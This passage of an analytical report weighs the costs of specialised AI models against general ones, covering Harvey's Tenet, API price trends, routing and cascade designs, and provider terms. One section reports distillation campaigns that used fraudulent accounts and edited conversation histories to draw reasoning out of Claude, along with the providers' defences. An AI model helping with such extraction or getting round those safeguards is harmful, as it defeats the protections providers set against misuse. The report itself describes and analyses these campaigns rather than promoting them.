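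Harvey had trained the case-law model on a large body of legal text, but it trained Tenet on long assignments. On the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, Harvey found that this training raised the score only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is not statistically significant. The base model supplied nearly all the legal knowledge, and training improved how Tenet searched a client's files and wrote up what it found.

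General models may acquire that skill too. The Next Web reports that lawyers on Harvey's staff and at outside firms, including Mercor and Snorkel, invented the disputes and case files used to train Tenet, and a frontier developer could pay for similar work. When Harvey announced Tenet, a general model already ranked above it on the main benchmark, although Harvey had earlier found that no general model completed a tenth of the tasks. The two results may cover different tasks, but they suggest that frontier models were improving quickly at this work. Harvey had not yet moved Tenet from research into its product. Pereyra presented it as one more model to which Harvey can send work, so Harvey can stop using it for any task that a rival model does better.

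### How fast prices fall

A specialised model can also remain more accurate than general models but lose its advantage if they become cheap enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They base this on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

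How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on games. The cost of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

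List prices show a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 prices and adjusted them for each model's capability, estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The list price of any one model fell only about 7% a year.

These estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score and count the whole cost of answering a question. Zhu tracks the general level of list prices per token, across strong and weak models. He could not establish that the cost of completing a task had fallen. But his token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered few of the cheapest models, so they can't be used to test Epoch's figure.

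Prices also fall in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when developers released new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. He found no decline between January and July 2026. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Haiku 5.5. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 did in May. A company planning a specialised model could see a stable API price for months and then lose most of its expected saving in a day.

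### A payback example

Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for an API and could do the same work with its own model for a fixed $1,500 a month. It would save $8,500 in a month at today's prices. If the API price falls 13-fold a year, the bill after t months is

bill = $10,000 × 13^(−t/12)

The bill reaches $1,500 when

t = 12 × ln(10,000 ÷ 1,500) ÷ ln 13 ≈ 8.9 months

The difference between the two costs over that period totals about $26,000. If labels, training and testing cost more than that, the company never recovers the money through lower bills. The total depends heavily on the rate of decline.

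| Yearly fall in API cost | Source of the rate | Months until the API is as cheap | Total saved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, when models first reach a score | 5 | $16,000 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 9 | $26,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after models reach a score | 15 | $44,000 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list prices adjusted for capability | 45 | $133,000 |

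A $20,000 project would pay for itself in under four months at the 13-fold rate. A $50,000 project, the cost used earlier for a contract model, would take about seven months at Zhu's rate and would never pay for itself at any of the faster rates. The 4.7-fold row is probably a better guide than the average for routine work that general models have handled for years, but the price may fall faster than 13-fold for work they have only just learned to do.

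Several other assumptions matter:

- **Running cost.** A fixed $1,500 a month is less than the rent of one H100 and leaves nothing for staff. At $3,000 a month, the advantage lasts under six months and saves only $16,000.
- **Volume.** If the company doubles its use each year and its server has room, the bill falls only 6.5-fold and the total saving rises to $36,000. If the API bill and the running cost are both ten times larger, the saving is also ten times larger, so a heavy user can recover a much bigger investment.
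- **Switching.** The 13-fold rate assumes that the company moves to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. If it stayed with one API model whose price fell 7% a year, its own model would save about $98,000 in the first year alone.

Switching also takes work, because the company has to test each new model and perhaps rewrite its prompts. A company with a good test set can do this quickly, but one without may keep paying an old price for a long time, and the specialised model's advantage could then last well beyond nine months.

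Some of the fall in prices might also reverse. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss. If this subsidy explains part of the decline, API prices could rise when it ends, and a company with its own model would have some protection.

The same arithmetic applies to Harvey. Fireworks AI puts Tenet's cost at $5.92 per task. A frontier price of $50 would take ten months to fall to that level if prices fell 13-fold a year, and more than four years at Zhu's rate. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks contain no work like a long legal assignment, so it is hard to say which rate is more accurate.

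### What private judgement protects

A hedge fund's private judgement may be harder for general models to learn than the rules on hearsay. Bridgewater AIA Labs found that GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on its document-filtering tasks, although it cost 43% more. Such a small gain would be expected if the models lacked the investors' own taste.

However, two models from one developer are a small sample, and Bridgewater published the result in June 2026, before GPT-6 was released. Bridgewater could settle the question cheaply by running each new general model on the same held-out documents, with the same expert instructions, and publishing the scores.

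A general model could also make Bridgewater's model less valuable without overtaking it. The best frontier model was already within two points of the accuracy the investors wanted. If a later one reached that accuracy, the main reasons to use the trained model would be its price or the value of its extra accuracy.

A company can put its rules, past decisions and documents into a general model's prompt instead of training a model on them, and newer models may make better use of that information. CMS accepts that retrieval works at smaller scales but regards it as an add-on that doesn't change how the model generalises. Bridgewater's experience supports both views, since written instructions helped a great deal but only up to a point.

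Private judgement also goes out of date. A fund's interests change with the markets, so its experts have to keep supplying labels. CMS asks whether they will do so willingly if they fear the model could replace them.

### Domain pretraining and task fine-tuning

BloombergGPT and Harvey's case-law model were trained on large bodies of text about a field, while Bridgewater and Mastercard trained their models on labelled examples of one job. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tests how much training on a field's text adds to training on labelled examples, using small classifiers that sort terrorist incidents into nine types of attack.

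Meher compared two models. One, ConfliBERT, was pretrained on texts about armed conflict. The other was ModernBERT, a general model with 149 million parameters, which he fine-tuned on 170,623 incidents from before 2017. He tested both on 37,709 later incidents, which is closer to real use than a random split. ConfliBERT was right on 79.34% of them and the fine-tuned general model on 75.46%.

The two models were almost equal on common types of attack, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95 for bombings and 0.91 and 0.92 for kidnappings. Meher attributes the gap mainly to hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults. But those three types occur in at most 1.8% of the test incidents, so missing them can't by itself explain a gap of almost four points. The general model must also have made more mistakes on other incidents, perhaps by wrongly adding the rare labels, which its training weighted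 very heavily.

Meher argues that pretraining on a field's text is becoming less valuable because general models are now trained on so much more data. The original BERT, released in 2018, was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, and ModernBERT on 2 trillion, which inevitably include a lot of reporting on conflict. The inference is reasonable, but comparing two models at one date can't measure a trend. ConfliBERT kept its lead despite ModernBERT's far larger general training, so specialised text still had some value.

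The value of pretraining a model on specialist data probably depends on how rare the field is in public text. In DatologyAI's experiments, adding domain data early helped more with symbolic music notation than with chemistry. Court decisions and financial news are plentiful on the web, so if a company pretrains a model on them, the next general model is likely to have the same knowledge anyway.

Fine-tuning on a task is less exposed to this problem and costs much less to repeat. Its advantage can still disappear if a general model learns to follow the company's written rules equally well, but training the general model on more public text won't by itself give it the company's labels.

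### Retraining on a newer open model

A company whose model is overtaken can train a newer open-weight model on the same examples. It still has its labels, its test set and any program it wrote to check answers, which together often took more effort than the training. Retraining a small model is cheap, but Harvey would find it much harder to repeat Tenet's two months of training every time Moonshot released a new base model.

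The source of the labels affects how long they stay useful. Bridgewater gets its labels from its own experts, so those labels can still correct a base model that is more capable than today's. Onit used a frontier model to produce its labels. Retraining on them would mostly teach a new base model to imitate that older frontier model, including its mistakes, and Onit would need fresh labels to match the newest general models.

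Open-weight models also get better for their size. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less. A company may therefore be able to move its task to a smaller base model and cut its own running costs while API prices fall.

This protects the percentage saved better than the amount saved. If the company's running cost in the example above also fell 13-fold a year, its own model would always be 85% cheaper than the API. But both bills would soon be tiny, so the total saving could never exceed about $40,000. At Zhu's rate the limit would be $200,000. The company would also have to pay for each retraining, and its hardware bill would stop falling once the model fitted on a single rented GPU, unless the company could share that GPU with others.

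Falling prices weaken the case for the largest models at least as much as the case for specialised ones. The model that matched o3-mini at a tiny fraction of the cost came from OpenAI's small Luna line. A company that gives up its specialised model to save money will probably switch to a cheap general model like this one. Its work would then return to a central provider but still wouldn't need a frontier model.

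## Systems that call a large model only when needed

A company can use software to send routine requests to a small model and only the hard ones to a frontier model. How much money this saves depends on how many requests are routine and how well the software identifies them.

### NVIDIA's case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, published in June 2025 by Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, recommends building AI agents with small models as the default and large ones for occasional hard steps.

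The first argument is that agents use only a few of a model's abilities. Developers write long prompts that restrict a general model to a few jobs, such as turning a request into a command for another program. Other software reads the output, so the model must produce one exact format every time. This describes the typical call to a model well, but one hard call can decide whether a whole task succeeds.

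The paper argues that small models are good enough for these jobs. It lists published results, such as an eight-billion-parameter Salesforce model beating GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. Most of the scores come from the small models' own developers, and many of the comparisons are with models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, well below the frontier.

Belcak and colleagues claim that a seven-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, but they cite a survey and three online articles for this and made no measurements of their own. The range is close to the ratio of the parameter counts, which is 10 to 25. Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap in computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, which is 4.6 times as many as a seven-billion-parameter dense model.

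The paper estimates what share of large-model calls specialised small models could replace in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through screenshots. The researchers listed what each agent uses a model for and judged which uses were routine. They didn't run a small model in any of the agents or give a count of calls.

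The paper concedes that large models have a head start, because the industry has built its tools and habits around them. NVIDIA invited critiques of the paper and promised to publish them. Its correspondence page has one letter, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. In the letter, Alexei Novikov mostly agrees with the paper, but points out that some people expect a single reasoning model to replace carefully arranged workflows. The reply to this is that small models can reason too. Novikov also points out that many financial institutions can't use outside hosted models at all.

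According to NVIDIA's project page, the views are the researchers' own. But their evidence includes two NVIDIA model families, and they answer the objection about idle hardware partly by citing NVIDIA's serving software.

### Tests of the 40–70% estimate

Nobody appears to have tested the estimate on those three agents. The closest test used Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system that makes five kinds of model call. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven local models and two hosted ones on 280 cases, without fine-tuning any. The best all-round local model was a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 that uses about four billion parameters per token.

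| Kind of call | Gemma 4, run locally | Claude Sonnet 5, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the user's request | 33 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Choosing a type of action | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Controlling devices | 110 of 116 | 115 of 116 |
| Planning an automation | 44 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Writing code | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Only the gap in writing code is statistically clear. But the samples are small, and Sonnet was right in all five device-control cases where the two models' results differed.

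The researchers then tried three set-ups on a working installation. With every call hosted, the system handled 40 of 46 requests correctly, and the API bill was $2.47. With only planning and code-writing hosted, it handled 39, and the bill was $0.70. With everything local, it handled 36. One person judged the results and knew which set-up had produced them. The bills exclude the cost of the local computer, one of two that NVIDIA donated.

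Most of the saving came from device control, which is an easy kind of call. It accounted for 81% of the hosted spending because its prompt lists every device in the building, about 28,000 tokens in total. Counting replaceable calls, as the NVIDIA paper does, can therefore understate the saving as well as overstate it.

Much smaller models were less dependable. When users asked for a device that the building didn't have, one model with about two billion effective parameters still tried to operate something in 87% of cases.

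A test at PayPal was less favourable to small models. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four routine agent jobs. They based the pass mark for each job on simple methods that need no language model, such as keyword search. No model passed any of the jobs. The largest model had a false-approval rate of 46% when deciding which computer commands could run without asking a person, against a limit of 17%.

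This result shows that a routine job can still be hard for a small model that hasn't been fine-tuned for it. It doesn't refute the NVIDIA estimate, which assumes fine-tuned models, and the main comparison includes no frontier model. The four-billion-parameter model was useful in a narrower role, reordering the top 20 results of a keyword search. Its first five results included 48.6% of the relevant items, compared with 44.0% for the search alone.

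Two other studies give less direct evidence about the estimate. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides work like Cradle's between models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and puts the saving at 52% at first and 70–78% once the agent has built up a memory of each program. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), replacing one agent in a team with a smaller model usually changed the success rate by only a few points and cut token use by 14–25%. But in a separate experiment, replacing GPT-5.4 with an open model of 120 billion parameters increased token use. These results make a saving of 40–70% plausible for some agents, but a company would have to measure the saving on its own agents.

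### Choosing before or after the attempt

A router picks a model before any model has tried the task. The home-automation system has the simplest kind, a fixed model for each type of call. Other routers predict from each request how well each model would do. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that, within a budget, the best choice is the model with the highest value of

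expected quality − λ × expected cost

where λ sets how much quality the company will give up to save money. Suppose a right answer is worth $1. A small model with an 85% chance of being right at a cost of 1 cent is worth 84 cents, and a large one with a 90% chance at 10 cents is worth 80 cents, so the router should pick the small one. If the small model's chance falls to 75%, the router should pick the large one. This works only if the predictions are accurate.

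A cascade runs the small model first, checks its answer and passes the request to the large model if the answer fails the check. Unlike a router, it can base that decision on the small model's answer, but it has to run both models on every request it escalates.

Let s be the cost of the small model's attempt, k the cost of the check, L the cost of the large model's attempt and e the share of requests that the cascade escalates. The average cost per request is s + k + eL. Using the large model for everything costs L, so the cascade saves money when

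s + k < (1 − e) × L

If each request costs 1 cent to run on the small model, half a cent to check and 10 cents to run on the large model, a cascade that escalates 30% of requests costs 4.5 cents per request on average. That is 55% less than sending every request to the large model. The cascade breaks even when it escalates 85% of requests. But if a strong model does the checking for 6 cents, the average rises to 10 cents and the saving disappears. Escalated requests may also be longer than average. If the large model costs 15 cents for each of those, the cascade with the half-cent check costs 6 cents on average.

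*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that two-model cascades improved average accuracy over choosing a single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points on five benchmarks. But the formula compares the cascade only with the large model, and the small model alone may be the better choice. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cascade that checked whether documents supported a claim cost 61 times as much as its cheap model alone and was 0.83 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

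### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A cascade's accuracy depends on how well its checker catches the small model's mistakes. Suppose the small model gets 80% of requests right, and the large model would get all of those and three-quarters of the rest right, scoring 95% alone. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the small model's right answers and wrongly accepts 40% of its wrong ones, the cascade sends 20% of requests to the large model and scores 89%.

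| Small model's answer | Share of requests | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 72% | 72% |
| Right, escalated | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong, escalated | 12% | 9% |
| Wrong, accepted | 8% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 89% |

The cascade escalates 20% of requests and costs 3.5 cents per request on average, but its accuracy is six points below the large model's. With a perfect checker, it would escalate the same share at the same cost and score 95%, so the company can't tell a good checker from a bad one from its bill or escalation rate. Per hundred requests, this cascade saves $6.50 and makes six more mistakes than the large model, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about $1.08.

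Real checkers can be worse than this. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used a cheap OpenAI model to check answers to school mathematics problems. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a half-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, probably because the better model's mistakes were subtler. On harder problems, a strong checker accepted only about 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, but it escalated 46% of the questions even though the small model had got only 39% wrong.

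The researchers also tried fine-tuning the small model on the corrections, which made it worse. The system's true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. They trained only once, so the exact numbers may vary. A company would need people to check a random sample of accepted answers to notice such a gap.

Some cascades use the small model's own confidence rating instead of a separate checker. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested this on 2,100 decisions about students' mathematical explanations at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Agreement with expert markers, corrected for chance, was 0.819 for Claude Opus 4.6. A cascade from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus scored 0.802 at 76% lower cost, but Haiku alone scored 0.783, so the cascade had little room to improve on it. A small Gemini model's confidence ratings were almost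 the same every time, and no threshold brought its cascade up to the large model's level.

### A smaller worker with a larger adviser

In the third design, a cheaper model does the whole task and calls a stronger model for advice at difficult points. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a feature of the company's API that works this way. The stronger model typically writes a plan of 400 to 700 tokens, and the cheaper model does the rest at its lower price.

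Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, compared the designs using two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash as the worker and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the adviser. They also trained a simple controller to decide when the worker should get advice. These are some of the results on 50 software-repair tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 18% | $11.48 |
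| Router (RouteLLM) | 30% | $25.03 |
| Cascade (AutoMix) | 52% | $59.68 |
| Worker with advice at random moments | 28% | $17.33 |
| Worker with advice at learned moments | 48% | $22.09 |
| Larger model alone | 62% | $45.90 |

The cascade cost more than the larger model alone and solved fewer tasks, as the formula predicts when checks are expensive and escalation is common. Advice with learned timing gave the best return, but still left the system 14 points behind the larger model. In 58% of its remaining failures, the main problem was that the worker did not act on relevant advice it had received.

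A stronger worker model isn't always better value. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), cheaper workers with the same adviser and a $100 budget did better than stronger ones on one programming task and worse on another.

### The Harvey and Fireworks test

In June 2026, Harvey and Fireworks AI tested pairing a worker model with an adviser model on long legal assignments. The worker, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when needed. It made an average of 0.83 calls per task, usually while checking a draft.

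| Set-up | Tasks fully passed, of 100 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |

Fireworks emphasises that the combined system beat Opus by four tasks at 39% of the cost. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about five tasks, so the lead could be due to chance. The combined system's six-task gain over GLM alone could also be due to chance. The cost difference is much clearer, although Fireworks estimated it from list prices and sells the platform that ran the open model.

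GLM alone was the cheapest per pass. Each extra pass with the adviser cost about $41, which may still be cheap compared with a lawyer's time. Part of the gain may have come from the extra checking. Fireworks doesn't report a run with a second copy of GLM as the adviser, which would have separated the effect of extra checking from that of using a different model.

Opus 4.7's result depends heavily on the set-up. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the source of the $50-per-task figure mentioned earlier, reports that the model passed 7.1% of tasks in Harvey's own test, which used a different sample. In the Fireworks test, it passed twice that share at $9.54 per task. Each pass therefore cost about ten times as much in Harvey's test.

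The worker is also a large model, with 754 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026). The test is evidence that an open model can take over most of a closed model's work, but it doesn't show whether a small one could.

Training the worker model may reduce its need for advice. The fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 described earlier passed 15 of the 100 tasks for $84 without an adviser. In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of the criteria after further training, which was more than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did.

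### The access that these systems still need

These designs can sharply cut the use of frontier models. In the Fireworks test, at most about $247 of the combined system's bill went to Opus, 74% less than when Opus did everything. In the home-automation test, spending on hosted models fell by 72%. Both results suggest that not every step of valuable work needs one of the largest models.

Both systems could keep working without the larger model, but they performed worse. The legal system passed 12 tasks without its adviser instead of 18, and the all-local home system handled 36 requests instead of 39. A company that lost access to a frontier model would therefore lose some quality, but it could look for another adviser. A bank that can't send client documents to an outside provider would have to host the adviser itself, which would bring back the cost of running a very large model.

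A customer can use a large model less and still stay with its provider. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on a test of difficult web research when working alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. A customer who chooses that pair buys fewer tokens from the larger model, but Anthropic still hosts both models and receives the whole payment.

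## How far specialised models free a company from central providers

A company may need outside providers to build a specialised model, to run it, or both.

If a provider withdraws an API, the work that uses it stops the same day. Companies that have downloaded models can keep using them even if developers stop publishing weights, but those models will gradually fall behind newer closed ones.

### The supply chain in three cases

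Building and maintaining a specialised model requires base weights, training labels or scores, a training platform, processors and updates. Onit, Bridgewater and Harvey control different parts of this list.

| Link | Onit (Olava Extract) | Bridgewater (document filter) | Harvey (Tenet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Undisclosed | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Labels or scores | An undisclosed frontier model | Contractors, corrected by Bridgewater's experts | Lawyers on staff and from outside firms; Kimi K2.6 as judge |
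| Training platform | Undisclosed | Thinking Machines Lab | Fireworks AI |
| Processors | Two NVIDIA H200s to run the model | Supplied by the platform for training | About 150 NVIDIA B300s for training |
| To update the model | New base, fresh labels from a newer model | New base, labels from its own experts | New base, existing practice tasks |

Onit is the most clearly independent in running its model, but it also relied the most on other models to build it. The frontier model wrote the training labels, and Lincoln and colleagues then filtered them with a panel of language models. Lawyers labelled only the 24 test contracts, so nearly all the judgements in the training data came from models.

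Bridgewater is in a stronger position because its own investors supply the scarce ingredient, which is their judgement. Bridgewater AIA Labs used the rented platform to avoid managing GPUs, and it has published its training method, so it could probably repeat the work elsewhere. It doesn't say where it runs the finished model.

Harvey relies on the largest number of outside firms. Moonshot supplied Kimi K3, the base model for Harvey's Tenet, and the judge that scored Tenet's practice work. Fireworks closely matched its training software to the software that ran the model, because small numerical differences between the two can destabilise reinforcement learning in a model like Kimi K3. Another platform would have to reproduce that work. Harvey also built its narrower products with Applied Compute, Baseten and Engram. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace any one of them, but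 Tenet is a LoRA correction that works only with Kimi K3's weights.

Harvey can keep a copy of those weights, but the licence has conditions. The Next Web reports that companies offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Harvey's annualised revenue is more than $350 million, but whether the condition applies depends on whether selling legal software counts as offering the model as a service under the licence. Moonshot can't switch off Harvey's copy, but it could dispute Harvey's right to sell a product built on it.

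### What providers' terms allow

Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers as training data. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are older but still online, forbid customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers may still use output to train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, provided they don't distribute or sell it, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement keeps the ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception".

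*Provision record* from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quotes a similar clause from Anthropic's commercial terms. The clause bars customers from using Anthropic's service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Anthropic's terms for schools use the same wording.

Under OpenAI's older terms, a company could use labels from OpenAI's models to train a private model that sorts its own mail. That exception didn't cover a vendor such as Onit, which sells its model's work. Onit would have to argue that a contract-reading model doesn't compete with OpenAI. A narrow reading of "compete" might cover only general-purpose models, but a broad reading could include Onit's, since OpenAI's models also extract terms from contracts. Onit hasn't named the model that wrote its labels, so outsiders can't tell which terms applied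 or whether it had permission.

The contractual penalty is hard to predict. OpenAI gives customers ownership of their output, so the ban on using it to train competing models comes from the contract. A customer that breaks the ban can be liable for OpenAI's lost profits. The agreement normally caps liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately training a competing model. OpenAI can also suspend the customer's access, which would be more disruptive if the company used the API for other work.

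### The dispute over distillation

Most of the public dispute concerns Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are the bases for Tenet and Bridgewater's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It described distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to competitors using it to copy Claude's abilities.

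In September, three US security agencies made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, some of Tenet's ability comes from a closed American model. The case against Bridgewater's base model is weaker, because the agencies date Alibaba's campaign to late 2025, after Qwen3-235B was released.

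Nobody has published an estimate of how much these models gained from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would supply 32 billion tokens, a tiny share of the trillions used in pretraining. The gain could still be large, because a relatively small number of good examples can teach a model a valuable skill. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

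Copying models is becoming harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), these defences include stopping users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, limiting or banning suspicious accounts, and charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable. But developers can still buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

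These defences against distillation may also affect ordinary companies that use a frontier model to label data. The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and a customer that sends tens of thousands of similar requests to label a training set could look like a distiller. The risk seems small, since Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. But a company that received altered labels might not notice unless people checked a sample.

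### Limits on Chinese base models

Using a Chinese open-weight model is generally legal in the United States, but selling a product built on one to the government may become harder. Zhou found no general ban in mid-October 2026 and described two proposals in Congress that had not become law.

- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", including software built on those models.
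- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from buying or using models from Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It also covers models derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation.

The second proposal would cover Tenet if Harvey tried to sell it to the department. It would matter much less to Bridgewater, which uses its model internally. Government contractors might avoid Chinese base models before either proposal became law, because replacing the base model later would mean repeating the training.

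US policy could also reduce the supply of new Chinese models. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), a rule the Commerce Department issued in November restricts remote access to advanced American chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule covers sales to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes chip limits combined with defences against distillation as a serious threat to China's developers. Beijing has warned of countermeasures if Washington constrains Chinese models, and could respond by restricting the release of weights.

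### If new weights or training data became unavailable

If developers stopped publishing new weights, companies could still train the models they have on more labelled data, use reinforcement learning where they can score the answers, and use a model's own best version as its teacher, as Bridgewater did. But they would lose the general improvements that come with each new base model. Harvey's training roughly doubled Tenet's pass rate on long assignments but made almost no difference to its score on hard legal reasoning questions. A halt would therefore hurt companies with complex work most. Mastercard would lose less, because a four-billion-parameter model already handles its transaction records almost as well as the model it uses now.

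A complete halt to open-weight releases is unlikely. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) lists models from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released one in October with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. NVIDIA has invested about $800 million in Reflection and has a commercial reason to support open models, because companies buy chips to run them. The larger risk is that the remaining models would be worse. Harman Kaur, technology chief at the software company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese models "tend to perform better", though she wasn't sure her company should offer them to customers.

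Under a strict ban on training with closed models' outputs, Bridgewater could continue as before. Harvey could keep its expert-written assignments and its open-weight judge, but it also used synthetic data and hasn't said which models produced it. Onit would need a new source of labels, such as an open-weight model, which might make more mistakes. If one lawyer spent an hour on each of its roughly 4,500 training contracts, at $60 an hour, the labels would cost about $270,000, compared with about $1,200 from Claude Opus 4.6.

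Specialised models could therefore keep improving for some time without new help from large developers, especially at companies with their own experts and records. They would improve more slowly, and some would cost far more to train. If the US agencies are right about Chinese models, a ban on distillation would also slow the improvement of the open base models that companies such as Harvey rely on.

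### What a company gains by running the model itself

When a company runs a model on its own machines, its documents stay there, whereas an API customer relies on the provider's promises about data. OpenAI promises in its services agreement not to use business customers' content to improve its services without their explicit consent. Providers can change such policies for new models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said this caused real problems with customers. A law firm that couldn't accept the policy would have had to use another model.

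Holding the weights also lets a company decide when its model changes. If an update materially reduces a service's functions, OpenAI's agreement gives the customer five business days after notice to decide whether to end the contract, but no right to keep the old version. Smaller changes may be harder to notice. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for launching Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see, in a statement quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2026). From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Self-hosting doesn't guarantee identical results. Mastercard's researchers found that changing the serving software can also affect a model's accuracy, but a company that hosts its own model can test such a change before making it.

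The clearest example of a provider withdrawing a service came on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

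Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) adds that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Customers had been without the models for more than two weeks, and Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls. A company running its own model would have been unaffected. However, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers that could switch to one of them may have lost some quality but not the service.

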